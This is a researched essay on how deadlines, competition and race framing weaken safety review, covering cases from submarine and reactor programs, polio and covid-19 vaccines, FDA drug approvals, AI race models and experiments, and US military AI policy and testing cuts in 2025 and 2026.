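The Columbia investigators' call for an independent technical authority followed from this comparison. They drew on SUBSAFE for a way to separate requirements from the schedule, and on Naval Reactors for its habit of seeking out minority opinions. SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization* describes an October 2003 hearing at which their chairman, Admiral Harold Gehman, said that by the time "cost and schedule pressures have resumed", NASA should have a process for settling safety disputes that did not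 depend on a senior manager stepping in.

### Small, closed and stable?

A skeptic could object that these methods suit small, closed organizations that build much the same thing for decades. NASA noted that submarine builders rely more on earlier designs and that a submarine crew has more chances to recover from a failure. It also called Naval Reactors a very stable program with three main contractors and relatively few suppliers.

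The claim about size is wrong for SUBSAFE, which covers public and private shipyards, engineering offices, suppliers and the fleet. Sullivan counted more than 100,000 people who had served on Navy submarines. The claim about stability is only partly right. Twenty-seven reactor designs in 55 years is about one every two years, and the Navy changed the SUBSAFE criteria 37 times in the first 11 years. It also certified submarines with electronic steering, which was new to the fleet.

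"Closed" is the most accurate of the three. The Navy is the only customer, so a shipyard that waits for a certificate does not lose business to a rival. The Navy also has dozens of submarines in service, so it can hold one back without giving up the mission, whereas Apollo 8 had no substitute.

The skeptic also has a point that review depends on what reviewers already know. A submarine must keep water out, and engineers can write down what a sound pipe joint looks like. The AEC's reviewers had no comparable specifications for a fast breeder, and had to judge each new reactor by argument. Separate authorities can help in both situations, but a system built on documentary proof needs someone who knows in advance what to prove.

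### The Cutter incident

Vaccine makers in the 1950s had a written standard, but the government stopped enforcing part of it when enforcement mattered most. Polio paralyzed about 21,000 Americans in 1952, many of them children. Millions of people donated to a charity, the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, to fund the search for a vaccine. The search was a national mission without a foreign rival. In 1954 about 1.8 million children took part in a trial of Jonas Salk's vaccine, which contained poliovirus killed with formaldehyde.

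Researchers announced on April 12, 1955, that the Salk polio vaccine worked. A committee of government advisers discussed licensing for about two and a half hours, and the government licensed five manufacturers that afternoon. The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, a charity, had already ordered $9 million worth of vaccine so that the companies could start production early, and doses left the warehouses almost at once.

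Salk believed that formaldehyde killed a fixed fraction of the remaining live virus each day. If the number of live particles falls tenfold every day, a liter that starts with a billion will have one left after nine days and one chance in a thousand of containing any after twelve. At Cutter Laboratories in California, however, clumps of cell debris got through the filters and shielded some of the virus, which survived longer than the theory predicted.

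Tests could easily miss the remaining live virus. Suppose a 100-liter batch contained one live particle per liter. A half-liter test would have a 61% chance of finding none, yet the batch would supply 100,000 doses, and about 100 of them would contain live virus.

During the 1954 trial, the rules had made up for this weakness. Three laboratories tested every batch, and a manufacturer had to make 11 safe batches in a row. Cutter did not supply vaccine for that trial. When commercial production began, the government dropped the 11-batch rule and relied mostly on the companies' own records of the batches they wanted to sell. Cutter had thrown away about a third of its batches after finding live virus in them, and nothing required it to say so. If a third of batches fail at random, the chance of 11 successes in a row is

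(2/3)^11 ≈ 0.01

so the old rule would almost certainly have exposed the problem.

The government also had a warning from its own laboratory. Bernice Eddy, who tested vaccines there, injected monkeys with samples from Cutter in 1954, and some became paralyzed. She told her superior, but the committee that recommended the licenses never heard about it. Like the AEC's safety committee, she had found the problem but could not reach the people who needed to know.

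The vaccine researcher Paul Offit counts about 120,000 doses that contained live virus. They caused a mild form of polio in about 40,000 children, permanently paralyzed 51 and killed five. The children also infected their families and neighbors, paralyzing another 113 people and killing five more.

The government had Cutter recall its vaccine on April 27, within days of doctors' first reports of polio cases, and suspended the whole program on May 7. Vaccination resumed in stages, with better filtering and larger test samples, and the small government laboratory that oversaw vaccines became a separate division with many more staff. Polio usually peaked in late summer, so delaying vaccination by a few weeks in April for more checks would probably have done much less harm than releasing the vaccine without them.

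### Operation Warp Speed

On May 15, 2020, President Trump announced Operation Warp Speed, a program to develop covid-19 vaccines, and compared it to the Manhattan Project. The program started with nearly $10 billion, a general in charge of logistics, and a goal of 300 million doses, with the first ready by January 2021. Vaccines were urgently needed, as covid-19 had killed more than 300,000 Americans by mid-December. There was also a race between countries, and in August Russia approved a vaccine before its large trial had begun and named it Sputnik V.

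Companies normally finish one stage of trials before paying for the next, and build factories when they expect approval. Warp Speed overlapped the stages and started manufacturing while the trials were still running. If a vaccine failed, the government would throw the doses away, so the extra risk was mainly financial. The program backed six vaccines of three different types. If each had only a one-in-three chance, and the failures were independent, the chance that at least one would work was

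1 − (2/3)^6 ≈ 0.91

Having several candidates also made it easier to pause any one of them. AstraZeneca paused its trials in September after a British volunteer developed a neurological illness, and its American trial stayed paused for almost seven weeks. Johnson & Johnson paused for 11 days in October. Neither pause stopped the program, because Pfizer and Moderna carried on.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell vaccines in the United States, had not always resisted pressure in 2020. In March it authorized hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Trump had promoted, for some covid-19 patients, and in June it withdrew the authorization. In August its commissioner, Stephen Hahn, greatly overstated the benefit of blood plasma from recovered patients, and apologized the next day. People had reason to wonder whether the FDA would also give in to pressure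 to authorize a vaccine just before the election on November 3. In Pew surveys, the share of Americans who would probably or definitely get vaccinated fell from 72% in May to 51% in September.

On September 8 the heads of nine vaccine companies publicly promised to seek approval only after a large trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. The pledge committed them to little that was new, because the FDA already expected such a trial. But it made accepting an early approval awkward for any of them, and officials now knew that they might have nothing to approve early.

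The FDA's career staff wanted a more specific rule requiring two months of follow-up after the last dose for at least half of the volunteers in a trial. Most serious side effects of earlier vaccines had appeared within about six weeks. The rule made authorization before the election practically impossible, and the White House delayed it for about two weeks. On October 6 the FDA included the requirement in briefing papers for a public meeting of its outside advisers, and the White House relented the same day. Trump called the rule a "political hit job". Publication gave the reviewers power they did not have by rank, as it had for the reactor committee after 1957.

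Pfizer announced on November 9 that its vaccine worked. In the final count, 162 people who received a placebo fell ill, compared with 8 in the vaccinated group of about the same size, so the vaccine prevented

1 − 8/162 ≈ 95%

of cases. The company had enough safety data to apply on November 20, and the FDA authorized the vaccine on December 11, a day after its advisers had voted in public. The White House chief of staff had reportedly told Hahn to authorize it that day or resign. Hahn disputed the report, and by then the threat could have gained a day at most.

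The two-month rule probably delayed Pfizer's application by no more than 11 days. That delay mattered because the disease was killing more than 1,000 Americans a day. It would have done more harm if the factories had been idle, but they kept filling vials during the wait because the government had paid for doses early.

| Step | Polio vaccine, 1955 | Covid-19 vaccines, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Production before approval | Yes, paid for by a charity | Yes, paid for mostly by the government |
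| Large trial | Completed, but without Cutter's vaccine | Completed for each vaccine, with earlier stages overlapping |
| Proof of consistent production | Reduced when commercial production began | Kept, with test results for every batch |
| Expert review before approval | About two and a half hours | Three weeks, with a public meeting |
| Pauses | After the vaccine had paralyzed children | During the trials |

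The 1955 and 2020 vaccine programs both took financial risks to save time. In 1955 the government also cut back the checks that would have caught a factory making bad vaccine, but in 2020 it kept most of them. The FDA's reviewers had an advantage in 2020 because visible caution helped the mission, since a vaccine that half the country refused would not have ended the epidemic. Reviewers who delay a reactor or a rocket seldom have that advantage.

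Large trials still miss rare harms. A side effect that appears in none of 20,000 vaccinated volunteers could affect as many as one person in about 6,700. In April 2021 the government paused use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine for ten days after six women out of nearly 7 million recipients developed an unusual kind of blood clot, which was too rare for any practical trial to find.

Warp Speed also nearly had its own Cutter incident. It had reserved space at Emergent BioSolutions' factory in Baltimore, although FDA inspectors had found problems there in April 2020. In early 2021, material from AstraZeneca's vaccine contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine large enough for up to 15 million doses. Johnson & Johnson's tests detected the contamination. The FDA had not yet authorized the factory, so nobody received a dose from that batch.

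## Measured effects of deadlines and races, 2001 to 2026

Case histories such as Operation Warp Speed combine several pressures, including deadlines, competition from real rivals and talk about competition, so they cannot show how much each one mattered. Talk about competition counts separately because a leader can tell staff they are in a race whether or not a rival exists. Some researchers have tried to measure these pressures by comparing hundreds of ships, drugs or players.

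### Cracked ships

During the Second World War, American yards built about 2,700 Liberty ships, cargo vessels of a standard design with mostly welded hulls. The first took about eight months to build, and the average later fell to about six weeks. Economists often cited the yards as an example of learning by doing, in which workers get faster through practice. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (2001) added wartime records of investment in the yards and of hull fractures. Accounting for the new equipment changed the estimated effect of practice. He also found evidence that the yards had raised productivity partly by letting quality fall.

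The main weakness of this comparison is that haste was only one cause of the cracks. The steel of the time became brittle in the cold, and cracks could spread far through a welded hull, so a ship's steel and route also mattered. The yards were also trying to supply a war and beat speed records while relying on inexperienced workers. The loss of quality doesn't prove that the yards were wrong to hurry. In 1942, German submarines were sinking cargo ships faster than the Allies could replace them, so by the simple rule for weighing a test against a delay, an imperfect ship may well have been worth having early.

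### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Drug reviews come closer to isolating the effect of a deadline. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that help fund reviews, and in return the FDA must finish about 90% of them on time. The deadline was six months for priority drugs and twelve months, later ten, for most others. Missing the targets put tens of millions of dollars in fees at risk.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for the drugs approved just before a deadline, though this estimate is very imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8).

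The FDA immediately disputed the numbers. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, the agency said it could not reproduce them, and an official pointed out that it approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, repeated the comparison with 337 drugs, controlling for disease, priority status and the company's experience. Drugs approved just before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of other drugs of later getting a new black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. If 5% of the other drugs got such a warning, about 15% of the drugs approved just before a deadline would. The odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. Carpenter and colleagues suspected that the harm came from the last stage of review, when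 officials settle the label and the plan for managing risks.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, replied that this data set contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious confounding factors. With their corrections, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli worked for the FDA, so he was defending his own agency, but his objection deserves weight because safety withdrawals are rare. Suppose 5 of 150 drugs approved just before a deadline are later withdrawn, compared with 1 of 187 others. The odds ratio is

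(5 / 145) / (1 / 186) ≈ 6.4

If one of the five has the wrong approval date and belongs in the other group, the ratio falls to about 2.6. These figures are invented, but they show why two teams that disagree about a few records could reach opposite conclusions.

When the FDA finds a serious problem in an application, it often asks for more evidence and approves the drug long after the first deadline. Some drugs in the comparison group may therefore be safer because they had a second review, even if nobody rushed the first.

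### The December surge

*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) avoided some of these problems by looking at dates that carry no official penalty. Its data cover more than 8,000 drug approvals from the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. If regulators spread approvals evenly, about 8% would fall in December. The actual share was 15% in the United States and 21% elsewhere. Approvals also rose at the ends of months, in the week before Thanksgiving (only in the United States) and in the week before Lunar New Year (only in Asia).

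Cohen and colleagues found that drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects than drugs for the same disease approved in other months of the same year. Drugs approved in the United States in the week before Thanksgiving showed a similar pattern. The December drugs were no more novel than others, and there was no sign that companies timed risky applications to come up for review at the end of the year. December drugs also had more reported problems in years when a larger share of approvals fell in December. These findings fit the researchers' explanation that regulators were trying to finish pending reviews before the holidays.

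The holidays make this the more convincing of the two approaches, since a drug's chemistry is unlikely to depend on when Thanksgiving falls. Its main weakness is that it measures harm by adverse effect reports, which are incomplete and increase with the number of people taking a drug. The American result held after controlling for market size, but with the strictest controls for disease and year, the December estimate was significant only at the 10% level. The European estimate was stronger.

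Cohen and colleagues also made a rough estimate of the deaths involved. Regulators in the United States and Europe approved about 77 drugs each December, other drugs had about 1,200 reports each, and 7.6% of American reports concerned a death:

77 × 1,200 × 0.20 × 0.076 ≈ 1,400

Under other assumptions, the figure rose to 9,000 deaths a year. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because a report of a death lists a suspected drug but does not establish that the drug killed the patient. The estimate also leaves out patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner.

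These regulators had a December 31 deadline, but nobody told them that the nation's survival depended on meeting it. If the result is right, a deadline can weaken a review even when there is no rival to beat and no formal penalty for missing it, much as NASA's February 2004 target did before the loss of Columbia.

### Competition without a deadline

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets most of the attention. Teams deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which records standard measures of how precise each structure is and how well it fits the data. Outsiders can therefore judge the quality of the work without relying on anyone's opinion.

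Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used the Protein Data Bank to compare proteins that looked important in advance with proteins that looked less so. The important ones attracted more competing teams, which finished faster and produced worse structures. Because important proteins could simply be harder to study, Hill and Stein also looked at research centers whose scientists had less incentive to publish first, and found a smaller drop in quality there. The centers may have differed in other ways, such as which proteins they chose, but this is still some of the best field evidence that competition alone can reduce care. A poor protein structure is also a much less serious failure than a poorly built reactor, because another laboratory can redo the structure.

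Their companion study, *Scooped!*, found that papers by teams that lost such a race received about 20% fewer citations, and that the effect on careers was modest. Structural biologists who answered a survey expected a larger penalty than the study found, so some of them were probably hurrying because they overestimated what they stood to lose.

### Racing to the Precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built the best-known mathematical model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice*, a paper they first circulated in 2013. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and some maximum m. It chooses a safety effort s between 0 and 1, and its score is

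c − s

because safety work slows it down. The team with the highest score wins and builds the first powerful AI. That AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so only the winner's safety effort matters.

A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

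Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.4 and 1.0 out of a maximum of 2, and enmity is 1. If each team makes its best choice given what the other will do, the outcome depends on what they know.

If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both choose full safety. A team that cut its safety to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 55%, but a win would then have a 10% chance of causing disaster, so its chance of winning safely would fall to 49%. With both teams at full safety, the stronger team wins by 0.4 to 0 and there is no disaster.

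If each team knows only its own capability, c, its best safety effort is c / (1 + e), capped at 1. The teams choose safety efforts of 0.7 and 0.5. The stronger team wins by 0.7 to 0.5, with a 30% risk of disaster.

If both teams' capabilities are public, the weaker team knows it can win only by cutting safety, so it reduces its safety effort to zero. To stay ahead, the leader must then limit its own safety effort to its lead divided by enmity, or 0.4 / 1 = 0.4. It wins narrowly, and the risk of disaster is 60%. With enmity at 0.5, the leader could raise its safety effort to 0.8, and the risk would be 20%.

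Averaging over all possible pairs of capabilities gives the following risks of disaster.

| Maximum capability | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Both know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

Learning a rival's capability can raise the risk, because a team gains much more by cutting a corner when it knows the race is close than when it might be far ahead or far behind. But this information can also make a team safer. If the two capabilities were 1.5 and 0.2, a leader that knew only its own capability would choose a safety level of 0.75, while one that knew its lead was 1.3 could choose full safety. In the last row of the table, learning about the rival makes no difference on average.

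The result depends on several strong assumptions. There is one prize, each team chooses once, each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit, and the teams cannot make a deal. If they could, information might lower the risk by letting each team check that the other was keeping its promise. Another assumption is that a leader who discovers a large lead will slow down, but the Manhattan Project sped up after Germany's defeat.

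In a later model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, closely matched competitors are also especially dangerous. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* explains that, in this model, investing in safety can increase risk by encouraging teams to deploy less mature systems sooner.

### The two-player race of July 2026

Models like these assume how people behave. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paid people to play an AI race game. They recruited 471 participants online and kept 338 in the main analysis, 44% of them from South Africa. Most of those who dropped out ran out of time or failed a comprehension test.

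Each participant played a company competing with one other for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time and then saw the result. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Each player earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a game lasted about nine rounds. The player with the most steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

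Unsafe choices carried a risk only for a player who won or tied. That player could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was

maximum risk × Unsafe choices / all choices

The winner's maximum chance of losing everything was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who chose Unsafe in three of nine rounds had a 20% chance of losing everything.

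Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, and that players' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand by a choice among six gambles, would affect how often they chose it. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, players in both the 60% and 90% groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time. Players in the 10% group, which was added later, chose it 64% of the time.

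The payoffs help explain why the higher risk made so little difference. Against a rival who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe move in nine rounds was enough to win the prize. Even when the maximum risk was 90%, that move carried only a 10% chance of a setback.

The clearest other pattern was copying. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were roughly twice as high after the rival had done so. The researchers attribute this partly to a fear of falling behind, but copying could also earn a player more. At the 90% maximum, a player facing a rival who always chose Unsafe would earn 5.4 units over nine rounds by staying Safe. Copying the rival from the second round on would earn 16.6 units without risk, because the copier would finish half a step behind and losers could not suffer a setback.

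The finding in the title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step by which a player trailed raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. That result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant in an analysis that ignored players' first moves (p = 0.11). After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimate was reversed, and leaders were more likely to choose Unsafe again. This may be because people who prefer Unsafe tend to get ahead, which would hide some of the effect of falling behind. Other experiments have found that people often take more risks when they are unlikely to win a contest, so the idea is plausible, but this experiment supports it only modestly.

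Fernández Domingos and Han also caution that the setback in the experiment hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI accident could hurt people who had no part in the decision. They add that every group had a rival and read the same description of the race, so the experiment cannot show how people would have played without competition, or with competition but without the talk of supremacy.

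### Words about a race

No published experiment appears to have changed only the national-mission wording and then measured whether people skip a safety check. The case for the third pressure therefore rests on documents and on experiments about other things.

In *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) sent 40 seminary students to another building to give a talk. They told some students they were late, some they were just on time and some they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 45% of those who were on time and 10% of those who were late. The researchers had made up the time pressure, so telling students they were late was enough to change what they did. But each group had only about 13 students, and stopping for a stranger is very different from reviewing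 a reactor's safety.

In *The Name of the Game*, by Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004), pairs of people played a game in which each could cooperate or take advantage of the other. About two-thirds cooperated when the researchers called it the Community Game, and about one-third when they called it the Wall Street Game, although the payoffs were the same. Ellingsen and colleagues (2012), in *Social Framing Effects*, found a similar effect with different names, but it disappeared when the players moved one after the other. The name seems to have changed what players expected of each other more than what they wanted.

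If race talk works in the same way, it could make engineers and officials expect their rivals to cut corners. Players in the 2026 experiment copied a rival's Unsafe move, and people might also cut corners when they only expect a rival to do so. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody has tested the full sequence from race talk to cutting corners.

In a study closer to this subject, Zhang and Dafoe (2019, *Artificial Intelligence*) gave Americans different arguments about an AI race with China, including a nationalist one, and asked what policy they favored. But the respondents were only giving opinions, and none of them was responsible for running tests or meeting a schedule.

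In October 2025 the FDA named the first nine recipients of its "national priority" vouchers, which promise a drug review in one to two months. Congressman Auchincloss, who has criticized the program, complained to the FDA's commissioner that the selection was not transparent. If these drugs later turn out to be less safe, nobody will be able to tell whether the label or the shorter review was responsible, because the program introduced both together.

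A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could run the 2026 game again with the same payoffs, describing it to half of the players as a national race and to the other half as an ordinary business project. The gap between the 10% and 60% groups was about a third of a standard deviation. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, they would need roughly

16 / 0.34² ≈ 140

players for each description, and somewhat more because paired players influence each other.

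## AI as a national mission and its effect on safety review, 2024 to 2026

American officials have described AI as a race with China for several years. Since 2025, some of the documents that use this language have also changed how agencies test AI before using it. Researchers can therefore compare the language with the rules in the same documents, and then check what the agencies did.

### From a new Manhattan Project to the Genesis Mission

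In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence. The term means AI at least as capable as people at every kind of mental work. The commission also recommended giving the project's suppliers the Pentagon's highest priority rating. Critics replied that the commission had shown little evidence of a similar Chinese program. Congress has not created the program the commission recommended.

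A month earlier, President Biden had signed NSM-25, a memorandum that told national security agencies to adopt AI faster and keep the country's lead. Despite this race framing, the accompanying rules set firm limits, at least on paper. They banned some uses, such as removing people from decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and required tests and risk assessments for others.

When President Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked a Biden order that made developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance" America's global dominance in AI. This dominance framing had no deadline, and because dominance can always be enhanced further, no official can declare the goal met.

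Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025, calling for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". He directed the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in one platform for researchers. The mission aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). The department's 17 national laboratories take part, and 24 companies and other organizations signed cooperation agreements within a month of the order.

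The Genesis Mission gets far less money than the Manhattan Project did, relative to the size of the economy. Matching the Manhattan Project's peak share of American output would take roughly $120 billion a year today, while the Energy Department's entire Office of Science gets about $8 billion. How much of the mission's funding is new is also disputed. Darío Gil, who leads the mission, has denied reports that he was diverting other research funds to it.

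The order's safeguards mostly concern security, such as vetting users and protecting data. This focus is less worrying for research on new materials, where an experiment can expose a model's mistake, than it would be for weapons. But in June 2026 Trump told the energy secretary to use the mission for national security work as well.

Britain presents its AI effort mainly as a way to raise economic growth. Its action plan of January 2025 aimed to make the country an "AI maker, not an AI taker", and a month later the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. China set a goal in 2017 of leading the world in AI by 2030. Its leaders now talk more about self-reliance and spreading AI through the economy than about a race to superintelligence. They have set adoption targets for 2027 and 2030. Public plans are weak evidence of what either country's military is doing.

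### The Pentagon's memo of January 9, 2026

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy applies both parts of the framing to the armed forces. The memo, from what Trump calls the Department of War (2026), describes military AI as a race "for the foreseeable future" and sets up seven priority projects. One of them, GenAI.mil, gives commercial chatbots to about three million military and civilian staff. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for tasks ranging from campaign planning to the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

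The memo's best-known sentence ranks the risks of moving too slowly above those of "imperfect alignment". It applies this ranking to every system, but under the simple rule for weighing a test against a delay, the length of testing should depend on how the system is used. If a chatbot makes a mistake on a travel form, somebody corrects the form, so a long test is hardly worth the wait. A long test is easier to justify for a system that ranks targets, because its mistakes may kill people before anyone notices.

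The next clause requires the department to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. The sensible reason for this is that an old model may be less accurate and easier to attack than its replacement. But the 30 days start when the company releases the model, and the memo gives no instructions for what to do if a tester finds a serious fault just before the deadline.

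Hegseth then lists "blockers" that the department must eliminate. They include slow hiring and contracting, test and evaluation (the department's formal checks that a system works and is safe enough to field), and the authorization to operate (a security approval that software needs before it can run on a government network). He tells staff to approach risk tradeoffs "as if we were at war". This comes close to the best kind of evidence that the framing itself loosens safety practice, because he cites the national stakes as a reason to relax checks in general. It would be stronger if he had cited them as a reason to relax a particular check.

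He was blunter in a speech at SpaceX that month, saying "we are blowing up these barriers" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*).

The memo creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, runs the board and receives monthly reports on the priority projects' progress, including how quickly they deploy AI. Unlike the Navy's SUBSAFE program, this arrangement makes the official who grants exceptions also responsible for speed.

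The memo also requires any office that refuses a data request from the department's chief AI office to justify the refusal to Michael within seven days. This shifts the burden of proof to the office withholding the data, a milder version of what NASA did to Thiokol's engineers the night before Challenger's launch.

Finally, under the memo, officials must measure deployment speed, development cycle length, system usage, and effect on missions. Future funding will depend mainly on usage and mission effect. Nobody has to count serious errors or failed tests, so a manager who stops a project to fix a fault will look worse on most of these measures, at least for a while.

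The board cannot waive a law. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the defense law for fiscal 2026. Many speed up adoption, but others require standards and a committee of senior officials to set policy on evaluating AI. Rules that exist only as department policy have weaker protection. The main one is Directive 3000.09, which requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before the military develops or fields them.

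### NSPM-11

On June 5, 2026, Trump replaced Biden's memorandum with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). It orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires rigorous testing and AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum is therefore more balanced than Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) suggests, which describes the change as a shift from governance first to speed first.

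The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It also says that no company may be able to disable or materially change a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects soldiers from losing a tool during an operation, but it also means that a company that discovers a dangerous fault has to persuade the government before switching the system off. The government's own ability to find faults therefore matters more.

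Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, argue that Trump did not name an office responsible for assurance, meaning the work of making sure AI is reliable and lawful, or direct money to it. They are right about the money but only partly right about responsibility. Trump's memorandum, NSPM-11, tells the defense secretary, the director of national intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) to write a joint strategy for AI risk and assurance, along with standard test methods, but it does not name a single office that must run the tests and can refuse to approve a system. They also write that the memorandum requires new models within a month, but that deadline comes from Hegseth's memo. NSPM-11 requires them only "without delay".

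The order of the steps is a more serious weakness. NSPM-11 canceled Biden's memorandum and the guidance under it on the day Trump signed it, but gave officials 90 days to write a replacement policy and 120 days to submit the standard test methods for review. The Pentagon's 30-day target for fielding new models had been in force since January, almost nine months before those test methods were due.

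### What agencies did

There appears to be no public list of the board's waivers. Kane and Chaudhry credit the Pentagon with removing rules that should have gone long ago, but they don't identify a test that the board waived. Some waivers could be harmless or even useful. For example, if one military service has already approved a piece of software, a second full security review by another service may take months and add very little safety. But a waiver could also remove the only test of a dangerous function. After the loss of Columbia, investigators could count NASA's waivers and see how many had gone years without review. Nobody outside the Pentagon can do that for the board's waivers, although there may be good reasons to keep some of its decisions classified.

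Deadlines are easier to follow, but only for the more public projects. Congress, for example, required a review of how the department secures its AI, due by the end of August, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*.

| Promise or requirement | Due in 2026 | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's model Grok on GenAI.mil | January | Available August 31 |
| First demonstrations of the seven priority projects | July 9 | Missed, according to Kane and Chaudhry |
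| Review of AI security for Congress | August 31 | Unclear |
| New version of Directive 3000.09, new AI policy and classified annex under NSPM-11 | September 3 | Unclear |
| Joint risk strategy and standard test methods under NSPM-11 | October 3 | Unclear |

Officials may have met a date marked "unclear" by finishing a document without publishing it. The test methods were due only for internal review.

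The delay in adding Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, suggests that the order to move fast did not abolish every check. Officials said in December 2025 that both products would soon join Google's Gemini there, but they arrived almost nine months later (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). ChatGPT was approved after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). An official still told Vincent that the department was moving at "wartime speed".

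This is only modest evidence that safety review survived. Both products passed Impact Level 5, a check of whether a system can safely hold sensitive unclassified data, but a model that passes can still give a commander bad advice. Contracts or engineering may also explain some of the delay, and adding a new supplier is a different task from updating a model already in place.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon's use of AI has grown quickly. On May 1, the number of AI companies cleared for its most highly classified networks rose from one to eight. The increase followed a dispute with Anthropic, previously the only cleared company, over limits on how the Pentagon could use its model Claude. Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon has not added evaluation staff or facilities to match. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation reports in *The Pentagon Needs AI Talent* that the department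 created more than 100,000 AI agents in roughly the first five months of the year.

The military also uses AI in combat. In the American campaign against Iran that began in early 2026, commanders used Claude, through a targeting system called Maven, to help generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Claude had reached classified networks well before Hegseth's memo. The speed of targeting, however, makes an undetected fault more harmful. Spread evenly over the day, 1,000 targets would leave less than a minute and a half for each. Many people presumably worked at once, so the real time per target was longer, but nobody has published how carefully they checked the system's suggestions.

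### The independent test office

The clearest observed change began before the AI memo. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation heads a Pentagon office that Congress created in 1983 after scandals over badly tested weapons. The director checks whether major weapons work under realistic conditions and reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. A major program cannot normally go into full production until Congress has the director's report. The office therefore gets much of its influence from reporting its findings to Congress, as the reactor safety committee did after 1957.

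On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He said the office had redundant and "non-statutory" functions that affected the department's ability to deploy the best systems rapidly, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He also expected to save more than $300 million a year.

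The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the result. In a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), lawmakers who oppose the cuts quote its figures. The office went from 126 authorized civilian positions to 30, and the number of programs it oversaw fell from 265 to 173. The load on each civilian position therefore rose from

265 / 126 ≈ 2.1 to 173 / 30 ≈ 5.8 programs

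or almost three times as many. The office also lost its contractor analysts, and for about two months its staff could not get into the contractor's database of test results.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. It warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", but did not identify a weapon that reached troops with a fault because of the cuts. Such a fault would be hard to find, since the people who would have documented it are gone.

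By the end of July 2026, the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website. The lawmakers asked Hegseth to restore them. Outsiders could use the reports to check whether the department had fixed a known problem, so losing them may matter as much as losing the staff.

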